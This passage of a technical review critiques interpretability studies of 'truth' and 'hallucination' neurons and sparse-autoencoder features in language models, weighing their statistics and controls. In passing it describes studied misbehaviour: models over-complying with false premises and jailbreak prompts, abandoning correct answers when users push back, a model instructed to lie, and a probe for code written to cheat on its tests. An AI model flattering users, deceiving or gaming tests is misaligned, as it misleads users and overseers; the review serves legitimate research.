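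*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known case of the same mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

Luck does not explain the accuracy of TruthV's neurons, however. In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons on full training sets of at least 1,000 questions each. Most were close to chance, but a few were far above it. On QASC, where guessing gives 12.5 percent, they calculate that a random guesser would reach 35.1 percent on 1,000 questions with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁶. The probability that any of 352,256 candidates would do so by guessing is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰. It remains possible that some neurons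 respond to another property that correct answers share, such as their length.

The benchmark scores come from questions outside the 30 used for selection, so neurons selected by luck can't inflate them. Voting also limits the harm these neurons do. For example, a panel for two-choice questions might have 252 useless neurons and 100 that are each right 60 percent of the time, all making independent errors. The useless neurons split their votes about evenly, while the others favor the correct answer by 20 votes on average. The margin has a standard deviation of about 19 votes, so the panel is right about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 98 percent without the useless neurons.

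Real neurons do not make independent errors. If the correct answers in the 30 questions happen to be longer than the wrong ones, many neurons that respond to length will be selected together and vote the same way. In NoVo, which uses attention heads as voters, accuracy stopped improving after about 240 heads, and Ho and colleagues found that it depended on including heads that make different mistakes. A sparse classifier, which was used to identify the so-called hallucination neurons, selects neurons jointly and can leave out duplicates.

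The effect of the small sample also varies by model. When Liu and colleagues selected neurons on the full training sets, average accuracy over nine data sets rose by 2 to 4 points in three models but by 10 points in Llama-3.2-3B. On QASC, that model rose from 50 to 72 percent. Its argmax and argmin panels also differed by 10 points on QASC (50 and 40 percent), although the sign of a neuron is arbitrary. Thirty questions were apparently too few to find the best neurons in this model. The full training sets had a small extra advantage because the researchers also chose the best panel size for each data set.

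### Location, words and transfer

In all four models examined, the most accurate neurons were mainly in the middle and final layers, and none were in the early layers. These neurons are the top 0.1 percent according to the paper's text, but the top 0.01 percent according to the figure's caption.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the value vectors have a readable meaning. For each data set, they compared the best neuron's value vector with the model's output vector for every word and listed the ten closest words. None of the lists had an obvious connection with truth.

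The TruthV paper suggests that these neurons may belong to a large group with no readable meaning, on the grounds that about half of the value vectors in earlier work matched no concept. But *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of words, not vectors, that matched a concept. Annotators linked 37 percent of the top-ranked words in GPT-2 to a concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. The average value vector had more than one concept among its top 30 words, so the study does not establish that half of the vectors have none.

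The search for words about truth also covered only one neuron per data set and one end of each word list. If a neuron's activation is negative on the correct answer, it pushes the residual stream away from the ten words examined, so the words at the other end of the list matter more.

Neurons selected on one data set worked fairly well on others. In Gemma-2-2B-it, neurons chosen on any of nine data sets beat guessing on each of the other eight. Those chosen on CosmosQA (questions about short stories) scored 81.5 percent on PIQA (practical questions with two possible answers), slightly above the 81.0 percent for neurons chosen on PIQA itself. Transfer was worse between less similar sets. For example, neurons chosen on the second CICERO set scored 55.3 percent on QASC, compared with 74.7 percent for neurons chosen on QASC itself. Liu and colleagues do not report how many neurons the selections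 share, so the transfer could come from a common set of neurons or from different neurons that respond to similar things.

### A ranking without a threshold

A neuron that reliably ranks answers to the same question may still be unable to judge a single statement. When Liu and colleagues pooled the activations of the best neuron for PIQA over all questions, those for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. The neuron's baseline activation depends on the question, and its activations for the two answers differ only slightly around that baseline.

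For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 2.1 for the correct answer and 1.8 for the wrong one on one question, and 0.6 and 0.4 on another. Ranking by activation puts the correct answer first in both pairs. But a cut-off at 1 would label both answers to the first question true and both answers to the second false, and no other cut-off would get all four right.

The loss can be large even for a good neuron. Suppose a neuron picks the correct answer 75 percent of the time, and the difference in its activation between the two answers to a question has standard deviation s. If the differences and baselines are normally distributed and the baselines have standard deviation 2s, the AUC for comparing a correct answer to one question with a wrong answer to another is only about 0.59.

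"Truth detector" is therefore a misleading name for one of these neurons if it suggests that the neuron can check a claim without an alternative to compare it with. This limitation applies to single neurons and not necessarily to the whole model. Li and colleagues' best probe did well with one cut-off for all questions, but it could combine a head's 128 numbers and cancel out part of the variation between questions. A probe on several neurons might do the same.

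On HaluEval, TruthV adds "Yes" or "No" after a text as a verdict on whether the text is free of hallucination, and each neuron votes for one of the two words. This allows TruthV to assess a single text, but the neurons now rank verdicts on the text instead of rival claims. For summaries, accuracy was 59 to 64 percent in three models and 84 percent in Qwen3-4B, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

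Liu and colleagues also did not remove or change any of the neurons' activations, so their results don't show whether the model uses these neurons when it answers.

### Correct answers that look different

In many benchmarks, correct and incorrect answers differ in style, which a neuron could detect. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answer, such as its length and number of negations, but not on the question. It separated true from false answers in the two-choice version of TruthfulQA with 68.9 percent accuracy. According to the paper's website, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. On HaluEval's question-answering part, the classifier's AUC was 0.973, mostly because hallucinated answers are much longer (11.2 words on average, against 2.3). TruthV's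 80 to 94 percent on that part is therefore weak evidence that its neurons respond to truth.

As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced every noun with a placeholder, which removes much of the factual content but keeps sentence length and structure. In Gemma-2-2B-it, average accuracy fell from 70.3 to 43.6 percent, where guessing would give 29.1. They conclude that the neurons rely mainly on content. This is fair for the average and for QASC, where accuracy fell almost to chance. On TruthfulQA, however, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 55.1 percent, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing remained.

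TruthfulQA has another weakness that could affect both TruthV and NoVo. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One trick is to pick the answer least like the others, since many false answers paraphrase one another. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators link such tricks to showing a model all the options at once. TruthV and NoVo show the model one answer at a time, but their voting rules still compare the answers afterwards.

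Suppose four false answers say much the same thing and the true one differs. A neuron unrelated to truth will give the four similar activations, and the true answer will fall above or below them about equally often. The neuron will then pick the true answer about half the time, instead of the fifth expected by chance, and a vote among many such neurons would nearly always pick it. The typical head in Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 36 percent on TruthfulQA, which is consistent with such an effect. A vote by randomly chosen heads or neurons would measure the effect, but neither paper reports one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a related control, running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

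PIQA avoids both problems. Each question has only two options, so neither can be the odd one out, and the six surface features gave an AUC of only 0.509. TruthV scored between 73 and 87 percent on PIQA, so its neurons carry information about correctness that these features can't explain. However, compared with picking the more probable answer, TruthV's score ranged from 2 points lower to 13 points higher across the seven models, with a median gain of about 3 points.

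## Hallucination neurons and their replication

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons whose activity shows that an answer the model is writing is wrong, whereas TruthV's neurons rank answers that a model reads. The paper reports that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to detect such errors, and that amplifying these neurons makes a model more likely to accept false premises and harmful requests. A 2026 replication confirmed that such small sets can detect errors, but found signs that other neurons could have worked as well.

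### From ten answers to a few neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model TriviaQA questions and sampled ten answers to each. They kept only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and left out those with responses such as "I don't know". This gave 1,000 questions of each kind and removed errors that came from an unlucky sample. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, rather than filler such as "The answer is".

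At every token, each neuron gets a score called CETT, the length of the vector it writes, gᵢuᵢvᵢ, relative to the length of the feed-forward block's whole output f:

CETTᵢ = |gᵢuᵢ| |vᵢ| / |f|

CETT comes from *ReLU² Wins* (2024), which uses it to estimate the error from skipping a block's weakest neurons to save computation. Unlike a raw activation, CETT doesn't depend on how a neuron's strength is divided between its up weights and its value vector. But like NoVo's lengths, it ignores direction, so it misses a neuron whose activation differs only in sign between correct and wrong answers.

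For each response, the researchers averaged the scores over the answer tokens and separately over all other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else. (The paper's formula for the labels marks the correct answers instead, which contradicts its text and must be a slip.) With θᵢ as the weight on neuron i, training minimises

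prediction error + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons.

The classifier has 1,000 positive examples and 3,000 negative ones, and 2,000 of the negatives are averages over filler tokens. Gao and colleagues included these to exclude neurons that respond to general language. But a neuron that is active on every answer, true or false, also helps separate the positives from the filler, so the classifier may keep it.

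The small number of neurons is also partly a result of the method. An L1 penalty keeps at most about as many neurons as there are training examples, so 4,000 examples could yield at most about 1.1 percent of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B. The choice of λ reduces the number further. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of detection accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering the TriviaQA score much.

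### Detection in six models

The researchers tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions and on three other sets: NQ-Open (general questions from web searches), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and their own questions about invented things. They sampled one answer per question and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. In each pair of figures, the first is the accuracy of the H-neuron classifier and the second is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons.

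| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
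| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-neurons do better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by more than 10 points. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they do worse than guessing. That model has only about nine H-neurons, compared with about 160 in Mistral-7B.

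The results on questions about invented things are harder to interpret than the others. A good reply has to say that the thing is unknown, so a classifier can succeed by distinguishing answers from refusals. In Mistral-7B, even a classifier using random neurons reached 80.9 percent.

### Over-compliance and pretraining

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 while running the models on four benchmarks. These measured how often a model answers a question with a false premise, follows a passage that contradicts the facts, gives up a correct answer when the user doubts it, or produces harmful content after a jailbreak prompt. All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense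 of truth or safety, and that this tendency is a cause of hallucination.

The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, switching the neurons off completely reduces compliance by only two or three points.

Gao and colleagues don't describe scaling random neurons by the same factors, so the rise in compliance might come from disturbing the model in general. A damaged model might fail to notice a false premise or change a correct answer to a wrong one. General damage explains the results on misleading passages less well, because there the model has to give the answer that the passage supports to count as compliant. That benchmark has a different problem, because the same answer would count as correct in a study of whether models stick to a supplied text.

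The link to compliance could also result from how the classifier was trained. If the classifier selected some neurons that are active whenever the model gives an answer, amplifying them might make the model answer more readily, even if they are unrelated to falsehood.

Gao and colleagues also argue that H-neurons arise in pretraining, before developers tune a model to follow instructions. When they applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of all six models, the AUC was above chance on all three sets of real questions. The neurons' up weights and value vectors also changed less during tuning than those of most other neurons. The AUC results are good evidence that the base models already contain the signal, but weaker evidence about these particular neurons, because the comparison was with guessing and not with random neurons.

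### Truth neurons in both kinds of block

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025; not the team behind ITI) had earlier looked for the opposite kind of unit, one that pushes a model towards the right answer. They searched the attention and feed-forward modules and called the units in both "neurons".

The model sees a TruthfulQA question with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order, and has to reply with a letter. Li and colleagues measured each unit's effect on the probability p of a letter with integrated gradients:

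attribution = (n − n₀) ∫₀¹ (∂p/∂n) dα, with the derivative taken at n₀ + α(n − n₀)

Here n is the unit's activation on the real input and n₀ is its activation on a baseline input. The formula adds up the changes in p caused by moving the activation gradually from n₀ to n, which the researchers did in 20 steps. They then subtracted the attribution for the false answer's letter from the attribution for the true answer's letter, which cancels the effect of units that merely make the model reply with a letter.

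They used only questions that the model answered correctly. A unit counted as salient on a question if it exceeded a set percentage of the largest value for its type of module. A truth neuron had to be salient on at least 40 percent of the questions, and its average difference on the second half of the data had to be significantly above zero after correcting for the number of tests. Most of the selected units were in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later ones.

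The next table shows accuracy in percent on TruthfulQA when the researchers set either the selected units or the same number of random units to zero. The last two columns show the change in points on two other tests.

| Model | Units | No change | Random units off | Truth neurons off | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | −3.4 | −7.3 |
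| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | −9.2 | −3.0 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 37 selected neurons lowered the score by almost 19 points, while removing 37 random ones did not lower it. But the comparison favours the selected neurons. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues adjusted the saliency threshold for each model until suppression made a noticeable difference while the model could still follow instructions. They therefore chose the neurons partly for the effect they then reported, but did not choose the random sets this way. OLMo-2-7B scored at chance level before any neurons were suppressed, so its 655 truth neurons come from a model that could hardly do the task.

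It is also unclear whether the units concern truth. In all three tests, the model chooses between lettered options, so becoming worse at that would lower every score. OLMo-2-7B dropped to 28.1 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25 percent, but lost almost nothing on the two-option version of TriviaQA. That looks more like trouble with the format than a loss of truthfulness. Li and colleagues report no random control for the two transfer tests.

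### Why an L1 penalty picks one of two near-copies

Truth Neurons tests each neuron separately, so two neurons with the same signal can both pass. The L1 classifier used to find H-neurons is fitted to all neurons together, so it tends to keep only one neuron from a group with nearly the same signal.

Suppose neurons A and B always have identical scores, and good predictions require their weights to total 4. *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (Kempe and Rosenberg, 2019) begins with a duplicated variable of this kind. The weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give the same predictions. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is 4 for all three, so it does not favour any of them. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares, is 16, 8 and 16, so it favours the equal split.

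Now suppose that B's scores are always 1 percent higher than A's. Using A alone still requires a weight of 4, but using B alone requires only 4/1.01, or about 3.96. Any mixture needs a total weight between these two, so the L1 penalty puts all the weight on B. An L2 penalty keeps both, with weights of about 1.98 for A and 2.00 for B. If A's scores were slightly higher on another sample of questions, the L1 classifier would keep A and drop B. With either sample, the L1 classifier selects a single "hallucination neuron" even though the other neuron is practically as good.

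### The replication in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for signs of this problem. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, and proposed five checks for any claim that a behaviour is located in a few neurons:

- whether the selected neurons correlate strongly with neurons outside the set
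- whether the same neurons return when the training data are resampled
- whether an L2 penalty ranks the same neurons highest
- whether changing them has more effect than changing random neurons from the same layers
- whether searches on other data sets and models find the same neurons

The table shows the AUC for both models and the first three checks for Gemma 3 4B. The checks on TriviaQA come from a separate run that selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

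| Data set | AUC, Gemma 3 4B | AUC, MedGemma 4B | Neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one | Overlap between resamples | Share also ranked highest by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.735 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 0.955 | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 0.612 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Detection clearly works, but Cavus and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it exceeds the original on TriviaQA and BioASQ. They compare an AUC minus 0.5 with a difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. They also write that the original figures they quote come from a different model family, but those figures are for Gemma-3-4B. Their classifier trained on TriviaQA allows a closer comparison. Its balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, was 71 percent on TriviaQA, 78 percent on BioASQ and 65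 percent on NQ-Open, compared with 77, 71 and 71 percent for Gao and colleagues on the same model.

The very high AUC on BioASQ may partly reflect the detection of refusals, because Cavus and colleagues counted replies such as "I don't know" as wrong answers. The classifier trained on BioASQ also did poorly on TriviaQA (AUC 0.626) and NQ-Open (0.646), whereas the one trained on TriviaQA reached 0.868 on BioASQ.

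Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a strongly correlated partner outside the selected set. This fits the two-neuron example, but it doesn't prove that the partners would work equally well. At a correlation of 0.7, two neurons share about half of their variation, and the shared half may not be the part that predicts errors. A more direct test would be to remove the selected neurons, retrain the classifier and measure how much accuracy it loses.

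The overlap between resamples is the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means that they share about six neurons, far more than random selection from 348,160 candidates would be expected to give. The poor agreement with the L2 ranking is expected, because L2 divides the weight among similar neurons and so moves each of them down the list.

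The searches on TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those on TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those on BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in the sets for TriviaQA in Gemma and for BioASQ in both models. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it alone, but have not done so.

They say the suppression results confirm that the neurons have a larger causal effect than random neurons, but the numbers give little support for this.

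| Model and data set | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the H-neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for random neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing the H-neurons changed accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons changed it by 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The reported significance tests compare the model with suppressed H-neurons to the unchanged model, not to the random control.

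Switching the neurons off made the answers slightly worse, which is also odd for neurons that supposedly promote hallucination. The model may have refused more often, which would count as an error here and fit the over-compliance account. But doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, so mild general damage is at least as likely an explanation. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether these changes harmed the model's other abilities.

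### Other domains and a more stable selection

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that switching off H-neurons in three models did not significantly change the rate of wrong answers (a difference of 0.19 percentage points, p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activations had no significant effect either. They point out that these results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured the effect of scaling on over-compliance, not on factual errors.

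Their main experiment tested whether classifiers transfer between six domains in five models. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. However, only one of the domains is open question answering. The others include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerable code, where a mistake is a wrong label, which few people would call a hallucination.

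In such tasks, a classifier may learn which label the model chose. If a model says "yes" too often, most of its errors are "yes" answers, and neurons that respond to "yes" will predict them. In a domain where it says "no" too often, the same neurons will be more active on correct answers than on errors. This could explain why some transfers scored far below chance, with an AUC as low as 0.210. The best transfers were between law and science, which both used multiple-choice questions.

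An L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily between neurons that are near-copies. One remedy is to add a small L2 penalty (the elastic net) and keep only neurons selected in most resamples. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) did both in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which often invents references. They fitted the classifier to 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that were selected in more than 60 percent of the fits and had positive weights. This left between 30 and 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons for each part of a reference (title, authors, year, venue and DOI). No neurons met these criteria when they shuffled the labels.

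Suppressing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 82.8 percent, and suppressing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. Suppressing random neurons instead gave 59.9 and 15.3 percent. The same procedure lowered accuracy slightly for years and by 6 points for venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain is about six references.

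Removing random neurons also had a surprisingly large effect, lowering the score on titles by 16 points. This control removed at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons, which should hardly matter, and similar controls in Truth Neurons and in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment had almost no effect. Until someone explains the drop, the contrast between selected and random neurons is hard to trust. The stability check solves the problem of unreliable selection, but it can't show that a model depends on the neurons that pass.

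### Random neurons and the residual stream

If many neurons carry the same signal, a large enough random set should detect errors as well as a selected one. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) reports this for four models on medical questions. Within the best layer, selected neurons did better than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and random sets matched them at about 300. Gate activations alone worked about as well as CETT.

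These results are less informative than they seem because, as in *Grounding Probes*, pooling data sets with very different error rates inflates the AUC. PMC-LLaMA-7B's error rate, for example, ranged from 7 to 75 percent across the four data sets. A detector given only the data set each question came from would reach an AUC of 0.758 for that model, calculated from the published counts, compared with 0.767 for the probe. For Meditron-7B, the figures are 0.770 and 0.796. A probe on almost any few hundred neurons could probably identify the data set. The objection is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the data set alone gives 0.667 and the probe reached 0.863.

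In their steering experiment, intervening on selected neurons changed the output slightly more than intervening on random ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the 16 combinations of model and data set showed a significant benefit from targeted steering.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, avoid the pooling problem by testing each data set separately. They read the neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compare them with the residual stream. To rank neurons, they use

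score = |average of δᵢ before wrong answers − average of δᵢ before right answers| · |vᵢ|

where δᵢ is the neuron's activation gᵢuᵢ minus the input to its gate before SiLU. They chose this difference because it did best or nearly best in a preliminary comparison. They ranked the neurons on prompts from CounterFact, kept as many as the stream has coordinates, and trained new classifiers on those neurons for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

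The table gives the AUC of small neural networks trained on either kind of input. The stream comes from the last layer.

| Model | TriviaQA, neurons | TriviaQA, stream | TruthfulQA, neurons | TruthfulQA, stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.843 | 0.826 | 0.769 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.701 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.761 | 0.752 |

The neurons and the residual stream work about equally well, and their results remained close when the researchers used the stream's best layer. So dividing the model into neurons preserves the signal but doesn't make it much clearer.

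This is expected because the input to a neuron's gate, which is part of δᵢ, is a linear function of the normalised residual stream in its layer. In Mistral-7B, the stream has 4,096 coordinates, so 4,096 different linear functions of the stream in one layer would normally be enough to reconstruct it. The same principle applies to the selected neurons, although they are spread over many layers. With this many neurons, a good AUC is not evidence that the neuron is the natural unit for truthfulness.

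It is not evidence for the selected neurons either. Derogar Odolou and colleagues selected the neurons on CounterFact, but random sets of the same size did slightly better on that dataset in all three models (0.829 against 0.825 in Mistral-7B, for example). This is probably because the method, like TruthV, scores each neuron separately and so selects many that are near-copies of each other.

Selecting neurons helped mainly when the sets were small. On TriviaQA, 16 selected neurons matched or beat a linear probe on the last layer's stream. In every model, sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons also outperformed the average of 250 random sets from the same layers. On TruthfulQA, the advantage disappeared above 64 neurons in Mistral-7B and above 128 in Llama-3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B showed no advantage at any size. The researchers did not change any activations, and they describe the selected neurons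 as an efficient way to build a compact detector, not as the only neurons that carry the information.

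## Learned features as the unit: sparse autoencoders

If a few hundred random neurons can detect wrong answers about as well as selected ones, the neuron may be the wrong unit for studying truthfulness. The signal may lie along directions that involve many neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives a general reason to look for such directions. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

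Suppose a cat face gives two neurons the activations (1, 1) and a car front gives them (1, −1). The first neuron's activation is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the dot product with the direction (1, 1) does, because it is 2 for the cat and 0 for the car. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but with thousands of neurons there can be far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons. A model could therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, an idea known as superposition.

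### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from a model's activations, without labels. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations, usually much longer than x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets most entries to zero and allows no negative ones. A decoder then rebuilds x as well as it can:

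x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec

Here dᵢ is the i-th column of the decoder matrix, the direction for feature i. The sum has the same form as the sum over neurons in a feed-forward block, with dᵢ in place of the value vector. But researchers train the autoencoder after the model is trained, and the model never uses it.

Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λS(f)

where S(f) is a penalty on active features, often simply the sum of the fᵢ, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, an autoencoder wider than its input could copy x perfectly and reveal nothing. With it, a few features have to account for each activation, and some of x is usually left over as reconstruction error. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. A truth feature will appear only if it helps to rebuild activations cheaply.

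### A truth direction taken apart

A learned feature can detect something without controlling how the model responds to it, like the feature for invented entities that failed to produce refusals in Gemma 2-2B-it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started instead with a truth direction that does affect a model's answers, and asked which features account for that effect.

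They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements, which it labeled "True" or "False". As a probe, they used the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, fitted to the residual stream at layer 20. It separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 even when the model was told to lie. Removing this direction from the residual stream changed the answer on 18.1 percent of statements.

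Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an existing autoencoder for that layer in two ways. The alignment ranking uses |w · dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction. The sensitivity ranking uses the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, the rate at which the model's preference M for "True" over "False" changes with the feature's activation fᵢ. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

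The researchers then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting their contributions from the stream:

h ← h − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The "shared" features in the table rank high on both lists. The last column shows how much the probe's reading, w · h, changed relative to its original size.

| What was removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
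| Features chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the best-aligned features moved the probe's reading more than three times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed half as many answers. It also took away more of the stream's length (13.9 percent, against 5.7 percent for the shared features), so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference in answers. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time.

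However, alignment is a poor guide even to the probe's output, since it ignores whether a feature is ever active. A feature that points exactly along w but never fires adds nothing to that output. The learned mask corrects for this by giving each feature a weight between 0 and 1, trained so that the weighted products fᵢ(w · dᵢ) reproduce the probe's output, with a penalty on the total weight. Removing the mask's top 16 features changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction, and only three of them were also among the 16 best aligned. Tiwari and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to alignment without activations, which is narrower than their title suggests.

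They also say that the shared features recover two thirds of the direction's effect (12.1 out of 18.1 percent), but this doesn't follow. Removing the direction eliminates the probe's reading, while removing the shared features barely changes it, so the shared features probably act mostly through the parts of their vectors that are perpendicular to the truth direction. Larger shared sets support this interpretation. Removing 54 shared features changed 26.9 percent of answers and removing 96 changed 31 percent, both well above the 18.1 percent for the whole direction. Removing all 126 changed only 10 percent, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Subtracting only the part of each feature that lies along the probe's direction would settle the question.

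Another reason for doubt is that, in a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as a fixed push towards "False". But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so the removal changed 12 percent of its "True" answers and 4 percent of its "False" answers.

Accuracy also fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, so about 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong, and at least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were on true statements. Yet fewer than half of the statements the model had called "True" were true. The shared features may therefore carry information about truth. Alternatively, the instruction to lie may already have brought the model close to answering "False" on true statements, so that a small fixed push was enough to change its answer.

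The random control is weak because few features are active on any one input, and subtracting inactive ones changes nothing. The comparison between the shared and the best-aligned features is more informative. In a similar comparison, the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers, and an equal number of features that ranked high only on alignment changed 8.5 percent, a smaller gap than in the first comparison. The effect varied by subject, from 24 percent on Spanish-English translations to none on statements about classes of animals.

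### What the autoencoder leaves out

The autoencoder's copy of the stream had an average cosine of 0.89 with the original and missed about a fifth of the signal. Tiwari and colleagues therefore subtracted only the chosen features from the original activation. This left in place whatever the autoencoder had missed, so reconstruction error could not cause the changed answers.

The reconstruction error can still contain much of the signal researchers are looking for. In a second experiment, Tiwari and colleagues analysed a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects code written to cheat on its tests. The probe's reading on the original activations was 3.84. The features contributed 1.00 of this and the reconstruction error 2.84, or 74 percent. Removing 50 features changed a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but only 2 percent on the originals. The researchers drew no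 causal conclusions from this experiment. They give this breakdown only for the code probe, but the features seem to account for more of the truth probe's reading, since removing 16 of them shifted it by 40 percent.

Which features a probe relies on can also depend on how researchers fit it. Tiwari and colleagues tried a logistic regression probe too, and it was at least 98 percent accurate on its training data at every strength of regularisation. But only about four of its 30 most important features were the same under the strongest regularisation as under none. The researchers left this probe out of the main experiment because its list of features reflected an arbitrary setting.

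### Features compared with plain probes

The encoder computes its features from the activations alone, so the features can't contain information about truth that the activations lack. They could still make the information easier to use. If two or three features stood for truth, a classifier would need only a few labelled examples to find them.

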